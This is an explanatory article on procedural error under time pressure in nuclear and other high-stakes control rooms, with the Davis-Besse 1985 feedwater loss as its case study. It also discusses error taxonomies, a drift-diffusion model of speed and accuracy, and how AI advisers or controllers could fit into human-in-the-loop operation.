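# Procedural error under time pressure and human-in-the-loop control of AI-driven systems

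## How plants are run by procedure, and where AI enters

Nuclear reactors, chemical plants, airliners and operating theatres all depend on people who follow written procedures, which set out what steps to take, in what order and under what conditions. A procedural error is a departure from the steps that the situation requires. Someone may skip a step, repeat it, take it out of order or carry it out on the wrong valve, or a crew may follow a procedure that does not fit the event. Engineers and psychologists have studied such errors for decades, largely because a crew may have only minutes to act in an emergency. Their findings now bear on artificial intelligence, because companies and laboratories are building AI systems that advise operators, carry out steps themselves or ask a person to approve an action, and many of these designs rely on the person to catch the system's mistakes.

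Most tasks in a nuclear control room have a written procedure, according to *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024), a paper from the Institute for Energy Technology in Halden, Norway.

### The crew, the alarms and the trip

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactor operators. The *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, which the NRC uses to train its inspectors, describes a typical crew. A shift manager is responsible for the safe operation of the whole plant and for declaring an emergency. Below the shift manager, a unit supervisor directs two unit operators at the main control panels. The "operator at the controls" monitors the reactor's power, water level and pressure, and has as few other duties as possible. The "balance of plant" operator runs tests and handles other work that would distract the operator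 at the controls. Outside the control room, field operators without a reactor licence operate local equipment and report plant conditions to the crew. The shift technical advisor, a post the NRC created after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, contributes knowledge of reactor physics and thermodynamics and gives an independent view in an emergency. A sample roster for one reactor at power has twelve people, six of them field operators.

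Operators check one another constantly. At most utilities, before an operator turns a switch, a second qualified operator confirms that this is the correct step, that the expected response is right and that there is a plan if the plant responds differently. When an operator receives a spoken order, they repeat it back and the sender confirms it. The manual calls for the peer check only "if resources are available", and in an emergency they may not be.

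A control room has hundreds of alarm tiles. When a measured value passes its setpoint, a horn sounds and the matching tile flashes. The operator silences the horn, reports the alarm to the supervisor, acknowledges it and opens its alarm response procedure, which lists possible causes and required actions. The operator also compares redundant instruments to check whether the alarm is false. This routine works for one alarm at a time, but after an automatic shutdown so many can arrive together that the crew suspends the routine. Operators then judge for themselves which alarms are normal for the situation and which point to a failing safety system, until the rate becomes manageable.

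Newer control rooms replace panels with screens, which hold more information but require the operator to navigate to it. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ATIM*, modelled how long it takes to find and act on one item on such a screen, using data from students and experienced operators who followed printed procedures in a simulated digital control room. One input to the model is one divided by the number of visible elements, so a target among thirteen items scores lower, and should take longer to find, than a target among four. On steps held back for validation, the predictions were off by about three seconds on average and correlated moderately with the observed times (0.664). The model is rough, but it includes the screen as one factor in how much time a task requires.

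The automatic shutdown is called a trip, or scram. A protection system monitors the plant and starts the safety systems when an important value passes a preset limit. Control rods enter the core and stop the chain reaction, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so the crew still has to cool it. *Developments in the Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions* (1985), from a group of experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes what operators should do next: verify that the automatic systems worked, diagnose the situation to choose a procedure, and follow it until the plant reaches a lasting safe state. Operators can also trip the reactor by hand, and they don't need permission when reactor safety is in jeopardy.

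The trip is an interlock, a mechanism that prevents or forces an action based on the state of the system, without anyone having to make a decision at that moment. A checklist, which is a written list of steps or conditions to consult or confirm, works only if people use it.

### Normal, abnormal and emergency procedures

Normal operating procedures cover planned work such as starting the reactor, changing its power or testing a pump. Abnormal procedures cover disturbances, such as the loss of a major pump, that the crew can often control with the reactor still running. Crews typically turn to emergency procedures after a trip or the automatic start of a safety system, to protect the core and keep radioactive material inside the plant.

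Severe accident guidelines apply once a reactor core has been damaged. *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* (Lochbaum, 2016) reports the results of an NRC inspection survey of these guidelines after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Every operating US plant had them, but only 77% periodically retrained workers in their use, 60% had included them in an emergency exercise, and fewer than half had administrative controls to keep them up to date. Lochbaum, a critic of the NRC who had earlier taught the guidelines to its staff, added that plant owners had since committed to maintaining them. The survey figures are old, but they are a good reason not to assume that a crew can carry out a procedure just because the plant has one.

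How closely a worker must consult the written procedure depends on the stakes. For complex or rare work, the worker keeps the procedure in hand, circles each step before reading it, performs it, and then draws a slash through the circle. For a routine power change, the document only has to be at the job site. Workers apply general administrative rules from memory. They are normally expected to complete steps in the written order. However, US regulations allow a senior licensed operator to depart from licence conditions in an emergency if public health and safety require it and no permitted action that would protect people as well is immediately apparent. Regulators have thus accepted that the written steps can differ from those the situation requires.

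### From diagnosing events to acting on symptoms

Before Three Mile Island, plants generally had one emergency procedure for each accident that their designers had analysed, such as a broken coolant pipe or a ruptured steam generator tube. Under this event-based approach, the crew had to identify the accident before it could find the right steps. The approach gives the best response to a particular accident when the diagnosis is correct, but it works badly when the diagnosis is wrong or two failures coincide. Lochbaum notes that the old procedures also gave little help if the prescribed equipment was out of order. At Three Mile Island, mechanical malfunctions began the accident and human errors made it "much worse", in the judgement of the President's Commission that investigated it. The accident pushed the industry to write its procedures differently.

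Symptom-based procedures start from measured conditions. Suppose pressure in the reactor's cooling system is falling and the coolant is getting too hot. The cause might be a broken pipe or a leaking tube. The crew would have to identify which it is before choosing the right event-based procedure. With a symptom-based procedure, the crew starts restoring cooling because the temperature has passed a limit, and works out the cause afterwards.

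The IAEA's experts distinguished three versions of the idea, which differ in how far they combine the measurements. A strictly symptom-oriented procedure links each abnormal reading to its own corrective action. Function-oriented procedures group the readings that belong to one safety function, such as heat removal, and direct the crew to restore that function with whatever equipment still works. State-oriented procedures use logical equations to combine all the readings into a single plant state, with a set of actions for each state. In every version the crew can act without knowing the history of the accident. The procedures need to cover only the finite number of plant states that call for different actions, rather than every combination of failures, which nobody could list in advance.

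The change matters most for time, because the crew no longer has to diagnose the problem, which is slow and easy to get wrong, before taking the first protective action. They must still notice the signal, recognise which procedure applies and act. Under the newer procedures, the crew also checks the same key measurements repeatedly, which gives them a chance to catch an early misreading.

The IAEA's experts acknowledged that an action that suits many accidents may not be the best one for the accident at hand. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical report on the procedures that the US industry wrote after Three Mile Island, raised the more serious objection that different accidents can produce similar symptoms, so a crew that concentrates on a few safety functions may reach an ambiguous diagnosis and respond ineffectively. The procedures had therefore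 postponed and narrowed the need to diagnose but had not removed it.

Many utilities therefore combined the approaches. In one country, the operators followed an event-based procedure while the shift technical advisor checked the state of the whole plant against separate criteria. If the plant crossed one of those criteria, the advisor ordered the operators to switch to the state-based procedure. This arrangement is attractive because the advisor works from different criteria and does not have to accept the operators' first guess about what went wrong. The two sets of procedures can contradict each other, so the IAEA set a rule that the procedure for restoring a threatened safety function overrides all others.

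### Three roles for an AI system

Most existing nuclear plants still use paper procedures. Each operator has a printed copy, and the crew stays on the same step by reading steps aloud. An engineering standard, IEEE 1786, sorts computerized procedure systems into three types by what they can do. Type 1 displays the text. Type 2 also reads live plant data and evaluates whether the conditions in a step hold, but it cannot issue commands. Type 3 includes controls and may run a sequence of steps automatically. The standard is not specific to AI, but its types also distinguish the roles an AI system can take.

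An AI *adviser* gives the operator a diagnosis or a recommended step, and the operator acts. In France's four N4 reactors, which began operating in the late 1990s, a conventional computer system that is a forerunner of the AI adviser selects the emergency procedure to apply from the state of the plant. Fernandes and colleagues report that crews had trouble understanding the system's logic and tended to accept its recommendations when in doubt. During an incident at the Civaux 1 reactor in May 1998, the operators chose actions that the selected procedure did not call for, and working outside the system slowed them down.

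An AI *executor* carries out the steps while a person supervises. Nordic plants have long used automatic sequences to start and stop their turbines, typically with 50 to 70 sub-steps, each with its own conditions. Researchers who studied 19 participants' experiences across five control rooms heard reports of surprising behaviour when control passed from manual to automatic, and of difficulty working out what remained to be done after an interruption. Emergency procedures may also be automated. Karnik, Kim and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Reduced-Order Models of Control Room Procedural Execution*, treat machine-readable procedures as a critical step towards automated operation, and they extract data on how emergency procedures unfold under different plant conditions.

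An AI *controller* runs the process and selects its own actions, and a person can stop it. None of the nuclear examples that Fernandes and colleagues examined gives AI this much control, though designers of new reactors already discuss one-button start-ups and unmanned control rooms.

A human is *in the loop* if the system's action needs a person's decision before it takes effect, and *on the loop* if the system acts unless a person stops it. An adviser leaves the operator in the loop, and a controller leaves the operator on it. An executor can work either way, depending on whether it waits for approval at each step or runs to the end of the sequence. An operator in the loop who responds too slowly may delay an action the plant urgently needs, while one on the loop may miss the chance to prevent a harmful action. Researchers use these terms loosely. Fernandes and colleagues, for example,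 apply "human-in-the-loop" to people who monitor a plant and intervene when necessary, who are on the loop by the definition above.

Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has developed an AI adviser for nuclear operators called PRO-AID. Its diagnostic part, which dates to the 1990s, compares readings from the plant with models of how each component normally behaves. When the two disagree, it calculates a probability for each possible fault (AIwire, 2024). A large language model then explains the fault to the operators in ordinary words. A symbolic engine connects the two parts. It is software that lays out the reasoning in a structured form and restricts what the language model can produce. In a release on Business Wire, Argonne makes the strong claim that this engine eliminates hallucinations, which are fluent statements that the data do not support.

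In 2024, Argonne tested the combination on a liquid-metal loop, a facility for trying out components of sodium-cooled reactors, and it correctly diagnosed faulty sensors. Such faults matter because a false reading can lead a crew that acts on measured conditions to take the wrong action. But the test did not take place in a working control room, so it gives little evidence of how a crew would use the explanations with a hundred alarms sounding. Researchers could study this at Idaho National Laboratory, which has a full digital control room simulator with models of four plants. The laboratory's *Staying Ahead of the Curve* (2024) describes its partnership with Argonne.

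Some evidence supports keeping a person in such arrangements. In a simulator study of complex emergencies that Fernandes and colleagues cite, crews sometimes deliberately did something that the current procedure step did not direct, and 67% of these adaptations had positive consequences. However, an analysis in the NRC's manual attributes three of every four significant events in the US nuclear industry between 1995 and 1999 to human error. The two figures are compatible, since a count of events leaves out the errors that someone caught in time. Neither figure isolates the effect of time pressure. Xiao and colleagues point out that late and incomplete responses may become much more likely as the time an action requires approaches the time available. People are often kept in the loop because they catch errors, but they make the most errors themselves when time is short, so it is unclear how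 much protection they can give then.

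## What counts as a procedural error

Whether an action counts as an error depends on whether an investigator compares it with what the person meant to do, what the written procedure required, or what the plant needed at that moment. A procedural error is a departure from the steps that the situation requires, so the last comparison applies. A step done too late to prevent the harm has the same effect as a step left out.

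Under this standard, a crew can commit a procedural error by following a written procedure that does not fit the event, and departing from the procedure is not always an error. US regulations permit some departures in an emergency, and it would be odd to count one that protects the public as an error. This standard is harder to apply than one that counts every departure as an error, because an investigator needs more than the document and a record of what people did.

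### How psychologists and engineers classify errors

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason sorts errors and violations by what the person intended. In a slip, the plan is right but the person carries it out wrongly, for example by turning the switch next to the intended one. In a lapse, the person forgets a step. In a mistake, the person does exactly what they intended, but the plan was wrong. In a violation, the person knowingly breaks a rule, perhaps to save time. Separating failures of execution from failures of planning matters because they need different remedies. A clearer label may prevent a slip, but it won't help an operator who is mistaken about which pump to use.

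Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, classified behaviour by how the person controls it. Skill-based behaviour needs little conscious attention, as when an experienced operator adjusts a familiar valve. In rule-based behaviour, the person recognises a situation and applies a known rule or written procedure. When no rule fits, the person has to reason from an understanding of how the plant works, which Rasmussen called knowledge-based behaviour. His scheme describes good performance as well as bad. It also separates two kinds of mistake: applying a sound rule in the wrong circumstances, and reasoning badly about something new. Practice in recognising events may prevent a misapplied rule, but it helps less when a crew faces an event nobody anticipated.

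Plant risk analysts often divide errors more simply into errors of omission, where nobody takes a required action, and errors of commission, where someone takes a wrong one. Analysts can often find both in the plant's records without knowing what the operator was thinking. An omission may leave a safety system idle, while a wrong action can disable one that was working.

Suppose a cooling valve is shut when it should be open. The operator may have forgotten it (a lapse), opened the valve next to it instead (a slip), believed the pump did not need it (a mistake) or skipped it to finish on time (a violation). All four look like the same omission in the records, except that the slip also leaves a second valve open. To tell them apart, an investigator has to ask the operator, whose memory of their intentions may be unreliable.

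### How a trained person loses their place

People who know a procedure by heart still make slips and lapses, which psychologists often explain in terms of activation, or how readily a memory comes to mind. Someone working through a sequence has to remember where they are in it. The activation of the current step fades unless the person refreshes it, and it competes with the activation of the steps just before and after it. If one of those steps is more active at the wrong moment, the person repeats a step or skips one, often without noticing.

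Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, tested how short an interruption can be and still make people lose their place. They built the task on the word UNRAVEL so that every participant would be an expert in the sequence and ignorance of it could not explain the errors. Each letter stands for a step, and after L the participant starts again at U. At each step the screen shows a letter and a digit that vary in style, colour and position, and the participant makes a two-way choice about one feature. For U, they report whether a character is underlined or in italics; for N, whether the letter is near the start of the alphabet or far from it. Every screen has features for all seven steps, so nothing on it shows which one is due. Each answer has its own key, so the researchers could tell which step the participant believed they were on.

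Three hundred students took part. About every six steps, a box appeared and they had to type a short string before continuing. The string was four characters long for 200 of them and two letters long for the other 100. The four-character interruptions averaged 4.4 seconds and tripled the rate of sequence errors compared with uninterrupted steps. The two-letter interruptions averaged 2.8 seconds, about as long as one step of the task, and doubled the error rate. The increase appeared only on the first step after the interruption. The students were no worse at choosing the right answer for whichever step they did perform, so they had only lost their place in the sequence, not their concentration in general.

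The researchers propose that attention to one step normally brings the next to mind, and that typing the string broke this chain by moving attention elsewhere. Across the task, wrong steps tended to be close to the correct one, as competition between neighbouring steps would predict, although the pattern was less clear immediately after an interruption.

The participants were students doing a low-stakes task designed to be confusing, so I would not expect error rates to rise by the same factors in a control room. A low error rate can also triple and still be low. Nuclear workers who circle and slash each step also have a written record of their place. But after a trip, operators carry out their first actions from memory, while alarms sound and colleagues call out information. The experiment gives good reason to think that a distraction of a few seconds can matter in those conditions.

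Some steps are easier to forget than others. In *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, Byrne and Bovair (1997) studied the postcompletion error, in which someone forgets a step that remains after they have achieved their main goal. The standard example is leaving a bank card in the cash machine after taking the money. Once the customer has the cash, they no longer have the goal that kept the steps in mind. Letting the customer swipe the card while keeping hold of it removes the leftover step. Similarly, in a plant, a worker may still have to return several valves to their normal positions after a standby pump test has given its result.

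Researchers have also tried to produce both kinds of error from the same mechanisms. The computer model in *Human Error as an Emergent Property of Action Selection and Task Place-Holding* combines spreading activation, deliberate rehearsal and decay. It reproduced a 30% effect of interruptions on postcompletion errors in a simulated stock-trading task, as well as Byrne and Bovair's experimental finding that such errors depend jointly on working memory capacity and how heavily the task loads it. This fit shows that the mechanisms are enough to produce the errors, but does not prove that human memory works this way.

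### Davis-Besse, 9 June 1985

Davis-Besse is a nuclear plant on Lake Erie in Ohio. Hot coolant from its reactor passes through two steam generators, where it boils feedwater into steam for the turbine. Boiling the feedwater also removes heat from the reactor. Without feedwater, steam generators of this design can boil dry in as little as five minutes, and the reactor then heats up even after a trip (a rapid shutdown).

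In the early hours of 9 June 1985, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant lost all its feedwater. A team of four reconstructed the event from interviews and automatic plant records for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985). The commission's *Davis-Besse Loss of All Feedwater* (2008), a training chapter, reports that both main feedwater pumps had had control problems since April and that one was in manual control as a precaution when the shift started. A computer display of key safety measurements was also out of order.

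At 1:35:00 a.m. the main feedwater pump under automatic control ran too fast and shut down. The operators sped up the other pump and tried to hold down the rising pressure in the reactor's cooling system, but at 1:35:30 the reactor tripped. A second later both main steam isolation valves began to close, apparently because of a false signal of low water in a steam generator. The closed valves cut off the steam supply that drove the remaining main pump, which kept going for about four and a half minutes on the steam left in the pipes. By 1:40 the water in the steam generators was falling below its normal level.

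The plant had two auxiliary feedwater pumps as a backup, which also run on steam. The steam and feedwater rupture control system starts them automatically when the water level in a generator is too low. When steam pressure is low, which suggests a broken steam pipe, the system cuts off water to the damaged generator and directs both pumps to the intact one. Operators can also trigger either response by hand, using a separate pair of buttons for each.

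The operator on the steam side of the plant had been trained to manually trip any system he expected to trip automatically, and doing so early would save water. With the shift supervisor's permission, he went to the back panel. At 1:41:08 he pressed the top pair of buttons, for low pressure, instead of the fourth pair, for low level. Each of the system's two channels then received a signal that its own generator had a broken pipe, so each shut the valve that admitted auxiliary feedwater to that generator. The system responded to those signals as designed, which left both generators unable to receive water.

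According to the plant's records, the right buttons would have tripped one channel only about five seconds sooner and the other no sooner, though he could not have known this. One channel had already tripped by itself on low level at 1:41:04, four seconds before he pressed the buttons. The other registered low level at 1:41:13, five seconds after he pressed them, but the system ignored the low-level signal because the low-pressure signal had priority. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission team considered early manual action to be normally a sound practice, but one that creates an extra opportunity for error.

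At 1:41:31 and 1:41:44 the turbines driving the auxiliary pumps ran too fast and shut down. The operator went back to the panel and saw which buttons he had pressed. At 1:42, about a minute after the error, the shift supervisor reset the system and tripped it correctly. The two valves should then have reopened automatically, but they stayed shut, and the buttons for opening them had no effect.

By 1:44 the crew had run out of options in the control room. Two equipment operators ran down three levels to the locked auxiliary pump room. Two more went to open the shut valves by hand, which took about three and a half minutes. The assistant shift supervisor decided to use a small electric pump that normally served for plant start-up. Operators could start it with one switch until January, when the company isolated it because its pipes would be dangerous if they broke. He now had to open four valves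 and fit fuses, at four different places in the plant. Colleagues had needed 15 to 20 minutes when they walked through the job earlier, but he took about four. Water from this pump reached one of the generators at 1:51:30.

In the pump room, the two equipment operators had to reset a safety trip on each turbine and open a throttle valve against high steam pressure. Neither had done this before. A more experienced colleague arrived and used a valve wrench, and the auxiliary pumps were delivering plenty of water by 1:53:22 and 1:54:46. The average coolant temperature peaked at about 592°F, roughly 40 degrees above its normal level after a trip, and then fell quickly. By about two o'clock the plant was stable, with no abnormal release of radioactivity and no major damage.

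### Separating the errors from the equipment faults

In its narrative, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission team counted twelve malfunctions, including the operator pressing the wrong buttons. This count shows how much went wrong, but it mixes people's actions with machine failures. In a separate chapter on human factors, the team identified four notable operator errors. It did not use Reason's categories, but its evidence supports the following classification.

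| Error | Reason's category | Omission or commission | Contributing conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-side operator presses the low-pressure buttons | Slip | Both: he sent the wrong signal and did not send the right one | Unclear labels; small buttons, knee-high on a back panel; no practice |
| Shift supervisor does not start emergency cooling when the generators are dry | Mistake | Omission | Poor gauges; belief that feedwater was about to return; reluctance to contaminate the building |
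| Equipment operator opens the throttle valve on pump 1 without properly resetting the trip | Mistake | Omission | Little hands-on experience |
| Equipment operator turns the valve on pump 2 with too little force to open it | Mistake | Omission | Little hands-on experience; fear of causing damage |

Pressing the wrong buttons was a slip because the operator knew what he wanted to do. But he had never operated this system by hand, and his training simulator did not include it. In Rasmussen's terms, he applied a rule correctly but lacked the practised skill to carry it out.

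The shift supervisor's error is harder to classify. Once both generators were dry, the emergency procedure required "feed and bleed" cooling, in which the crew pumps water into the reactor's cooling system and lets hot coolant escape through a relief valve into the containment building. The generators met the procedure's definition of dry at 1:48:51. A colleague had twice suggested feed and bleed, and the operations superintendent had told the supervisor by telephone to prepare for it. The supervisor waited, knowing that feed and bleed would mean days of cleanup.

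On the evidence, this was more likely a mistake than a violation, which means knowingly breaking a rule. The procedure defined a dry generator as one with pressure below 960 pounds per square inch and falling, or with less than 8 inches of water. The crew had no recorder to show the pressure trend, and their level gauge ran from 0 to 250 inches. As far as the investigators could tell, nobody in the control room fully realised that the generators had met the definition. The supervisor said he had wanted to wait until the procedure required the step.

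In the one clear violation that night, the equipment operators ran, although company policy forbade it. Running helped, and since the situation called for speed, it was not a procedural error. The operator responsible for the reactor's relief valve also took the step the situation required, even though he had misunderstood the situation. As pressure rose, the valve opened three times. He missed the first two because he was away from his console on another task, for about two minutes rather than the 20 to 30 seconds he thought. The third time, the valve stuck open. He wrongly concluded from an indirect indicator that it had closed, but he shut the backup valve as a precaution, 24 seconds after the relief valve had opened.

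The equipment also had faults. Toledo Edison, the company that ran the plant, concluded that badly set switches had probably stopped the motors on the two auxiliary feedwater valves before the valves could open against the pressure. Nobody had tested the valves under such pressure, although one had stuck in the same way in March 1984. The company's leading explanation for the runaway auxiliary turbines was that steam had condensed in the supply pipes and the hot water had flashed back into steam inside the turbines.

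These faults were linked to the slip. The valves could fail to reopen only because the wrong buttons had closed them. Those buttons also made each turbine draw steam from the opposite generator through a long crossover pipe, where large amounts of water were likely to collect. Toledo Edison had never tested the pumps in that arrangement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission team concluded that the slip would have had no significant effect if the auxiliary feedwater equipment had worked as designed. That is true, but if the company's explanation is right, the auxiliary system might have worked that night had the operator pressed the right buttons.

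### When the training or the procedure is wrong

A relief valve also stuck open at Three Mile Island in March 1979, with much worse results. Coolant was escaping through it, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the lost water. The operators then saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the pressure of the cooling system. Their training had warned them strongly against letting this tank fill, because they would then lose control of the pressure, so they cut back the emergency water. The system was still losing coolant, and part of the core melted.

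Cutting back the water was a procedural error because the plant needed more of it. The error was a rule-based mistake rather than a slip or lapse, since the operators did what they intended. They were following a rule, as they understood it, that was sensible in normal operation but dangerous in this event. An auditor who compared their actions only with their training on that rule might have found nothing wrong.

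The operators at Three Mile Island were not necessarily at fault, although they were at the controls. The error began with the people who taught them the rule without its limits and with those who failed to pass on a warning. The President's Commission found that after a similar event at Davis-Besse in 1977, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had warned that operators might stop the emergency water too soon. The warning did not reach the crew at Three Mile Island.

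In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) studied what crews do when procedures fall short. Up to 11 crews from each of two plants took part in two simulated emergencies, which gave 38 cases. In one, reactor coolant leaked into a connected cooling system. In the other, the plant lost feedwater while a relief valve leaked.

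The researchers chose events that the written procedures did not fully cover. In one version of the coolant leak, the crews had to find and isolate the leak without explicit guidance. In another, a suitable procedure existed, but the instructions for moving between procedures did not always lead to it. Most crews actively looked for the source, using diagrams and alarm printouts as well as the procedures. Some noticed that they were going around in an unproductive loop and found another route. A strict auditor might record leaving the loop as an error, but by the definition used here the error would have been to stay in it, even if the crew followed each step faithfully.

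The loss of feedwater shows a limit of the definition. As the relief valve leaked, conditions in the reactor's cooling system grew worse. Starting a safety system by hand would have dealt with this but might have delayed the return of normal cooling. A caution in the procedure let crews choose to start the system if conditions "degraded". Most crews did not realise they had this choice, and most let conditions worsen to a point where the procedure gave clear instructions. It isn't obvious that they were wrong to wait. If a situation has no single correct step, there may be no departure to call a procedural error.

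In each scenario, at least one crew, or about 10% of those taking part, had difficulty identifying and handling the problem. Roth and colleagues concluded that crews have to understand the situation even when they have detailed procedures. The scenarios were deliberately hard, so the 10% figure does not measure how often crews fail in real emergencies. After Davis-Besse, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission team had similarly judged that relying on detailed step-by-step procedures was impractical for events beyond those the plant was designed to withstand.

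### Does "human error" blame the wrong person?

Safety researchers, including Sidney Dekker, have objected that "human error" is a poor explanation for an accident. Investigators tend to apply the label to the last person who touched the controls, and may then stop looking for other causes. Hindsight makes this worse, because the right step is often obvious only after the accident, and not to an operator with broken displays and a few minutes to act.

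The Davis-Besse event strongly supports this objection. In January 1985, five months before the event, Toledo Edison told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the manual buttons of the rupture control system were among the main items in the control room that needed improvement. The company's own analysis had described an operator error with the same result, water cut off from both generators. The company planned to finish the redesign by late 1986. The NRC team found that the underlying cause of the event was the company's lack of attention to detail in looking after its equipment. An account that stopped at the operator pressing the wrong button would omit both the known design problem and this underlying cause.

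An investigator can record an error without blaming the person who made it. A departure from the required steps is a fact about the event. The investigator can ask afterwards who should have prevented it, and the answer may be a designer, a trainer, a manager or whoever wrote the procedure. Refusing to record the error discards evidence about where people go wrong.

I find the reply convincing, provided that the investigation goes on to the second question, as the team at Davis-Besse did. The team concluded that the operator would probably not have made the slip if the buttons had been better placed and labeled. To reach that conclusion, it had to establish which buttons he had pressed and which he had meant to press.

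## Time pressure and how it changes performance

The five minutes or so in which the steam generators at Davis-Besse could boil dry would be plenty of time to press a button, but not to do a job that takes a quarter of an hour. To know whether a crew is short of time, an analyst has to compare the time they have with the time they need. Time pressure can therefore be defined as a ratio:

time pressure = time required / time available

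Time available runs from the first usable signal until an action can no longer prevent the harm. Time required is how long the crew needs to notice the signal, diagnose the problem, decide what to do and do it. If the ratio of time required to time available is 0.5, the crew has time to do everything twice. As the ratio approaches one, they lose the margin for correcting a mistake. Above one, they will be too late even if they make no mistakes, unless they find a quicker way.

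Suppose a tank will overflow 20 minutes after the first alarm. The crew needs two minutes to notice the alarm and look up the response, five to find the cause, one to decide, and four for a field operator to reach a valve and shut it. The response therefore takes 12 of the 20 minutes available, a ratio of 0.6. If a second fault obscures the cause and finding it takes 15 minutes instead of five, the total rises to 22 minutes and the ratio to 1.1. A faulty sensor that delays the first alarm by 10 minutes has a similar effect, because the crew then has 10 minutes for 12 minutes of work.

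Researchers can measure the time required in a simulator. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran ten exercises with 24 groups of operators in a simulated control room, and the computer recorded their response times. Because crews differ, the slowest crew may need more time than is available even when the average crew has a comfortable margin. Teamwork also takes time. Repeating an order back, for example, makes a misunderstanding less likely but adds a few seconds. The NRC's *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis* (2016) lists teamwork as one of the five functions through which people accomplish a task, alongside detecting, understanding, deciding and acting.

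### Stress, workload and felt urgency

People often use "time pressure" to mean three other conditions that tend to accompany it, but each can occur with little or none of the others.

| Condition | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Time required is close to or above time available | On a quiet night, one minor alarm sounds. The operator calmly finishes a log entry first, unaware that a tank is about to overflow |
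| Stress | A strained reaction to demands that seem to exceed one's resources | A trainee takes an untimed oral examination, one simple question at a time |
| Workload | The amount of work a person has to handle at once | During a planned shutdown, an experienced operator keeps track of six routine tests, all of which can wait |
| Felt urgency | The sense that one has to hurry | An operator rushes a routine valve check out of habit, though it is not due until the next day |

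Felt urgency matters because people act on their own estimate of the ratio. An operator who wrongly believes that time is short may take the same shortcuts as one who is right, so a mistaken belief also counts as time pressure. A display of the time remaining could correct that belief, but a real shortage calls for less work or an earlier signal.

One of the NRC's methods for estimating error uses two terms that are easy to confuse. The NRC calculates one probability from "time availability" (the shortage itself) and treats "time pressure and stress" (how the situation affects people) as a separate influence on the crew.

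Two people facing the same ratio may not be equally stressed. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 25 emergency medical workers in the United States, summarises earlier research on how people's responses depend on whether they think they have the resources to cope. Those who think they do treat the situation as a challenge, which can sharpen their attention and movement, while those who don't see a threat, and their working memory and understanding of the task as a whole tend to suffer.

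### What people do when time runs short

In the 1980s, the decision researchers John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson found that people under time pressure first work faster and look at less of the information. Under severe pressure, they change how they choose. In a plant, these changes can lead to errors in several ways.

The simplest effect of time pressure is that people decide on less evidence. An operator who sees a pressure reading fall might normally compare three instruments before naming a cause, but consult only one when time is short. This can be sensible, because the plant's condition may get worse while the operator takes more readings, but it also makes the operator more likely to be wrong.

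Attention also narrows. J. A. Easterbrook argued in 1959 that people use fewer cues as they become more aroused, and drop the peripheral ones first. Slight narrowing may help by shutting out distractions, but further narrowing shuts out things that matter. Hou and colleagues call this tunnel vision in emergency medicine, where a medic absorbed in a procedure may not notice that the patient is deteriorating. Narrowed attention does not necessarily shorten the search, because an operator can read one gauge repeatedly without looking at the one beside it.

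A third change is that people switch to simpler strategies. A crew choosing one of three pumps, for example, could compare them on capacity, reliability and ease of access, or could start the first one that has power. The simple rule ignores most of the information, but it isn't always worse. When Payne and his colleagues simulated such choices on a computer, some simple rules did better under tight time limits than a thorough comparison that ran out of time. The psychologist Gary Klein found that experienced fireground commanders rarely compare options. They recognise the kind of situation they are in and take the first action that seems workable. This is fast and often works well, but it relies on the new situation being like the old ones.

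Checks are tempting to skip because they usually find nothing. Skipping one always saves time and does harm only when there was an error to find. Suppose an operator gets 1% of steps wrong, and a colleague's ten-second check catches four out of five of those errors. Over 30 steps, dropping the checks saves five minutes but raises the chance of at least one uncaught error from about 6% to 26%, even though the operator's own error rate hasn't changed. The size of this effect in practice is hard to establish. Nikolic and Sarter (2007), who studied 12 airline pilots in a one-hour simulated flight, noted that researchers had concentrated on how people detect errors and knew little about how they diagnose and recover from them.

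Finally, people may act before they understand the situation. If an operator guesses that a particular pipe is leaking and isolates it, the readings will then reflect both the original fault and the operator's action, which makes a wrong guess harder to discover. Symptom-based procedures rely on acting early, so it is not always a mistake. It becomes dangerous when the action suits only one cause and nobody has confirmed that cause. Waiting for certainty is also risky, as when the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse held back from feed and bleed.

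### A model of speed and accuracy

The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, describes precisely what happens when people decide on less evidence. It applies to quick choices between two options, such as whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. In the model, a marker starts midway between two boundaries, one for the correct answer and one for the wrong answer. As the person looks at the dots, the evidence pushes the marker towards the correct boundary on average, while random noise moves it back and forth. The person answers when the marker reaches either boundary.

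Three quantities determine the error rate. The rate of evidence, *v*, is the average speed at which the marker drifts towards the correct boundary. The noise, *s*, is the size of the random movement. The boundary separation, *a*, represents caution, because a marker with further to travel needs more evidence to reach a boundary. For a start midway between the boundaries, the probability of error is:

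P(error) = 1 / (1 + exp(*va*/*s*²))

The odds of a correct answer are exp(*va*/*s*²) to one. With *v* = 0.2, *s* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.12, the exponent is 0.2 × 0.12 / 0.01 = 2.4, so the odds are about 11 to one and the person is wrong about 8% of the time. Someone in a hurry might halve the boundary separation, *a*, to 0.06. The exponent then falls to 1.2, the odds fall to about 3.3 to one, and the error rate rises to 23%.

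The model also gives the marker's average time to reach a boundary as (*a*/2*v*) × tanh(*va*/2*s*²), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. This time excludes seeing the dots and pressing a key. In the table, *s* is 0.1 throughout.

| Rate of evidence (*v*) | Boundary separation (*a*) | Error rate | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.8% | 0.59 seconds |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 8.3% | 0.25 seconds |
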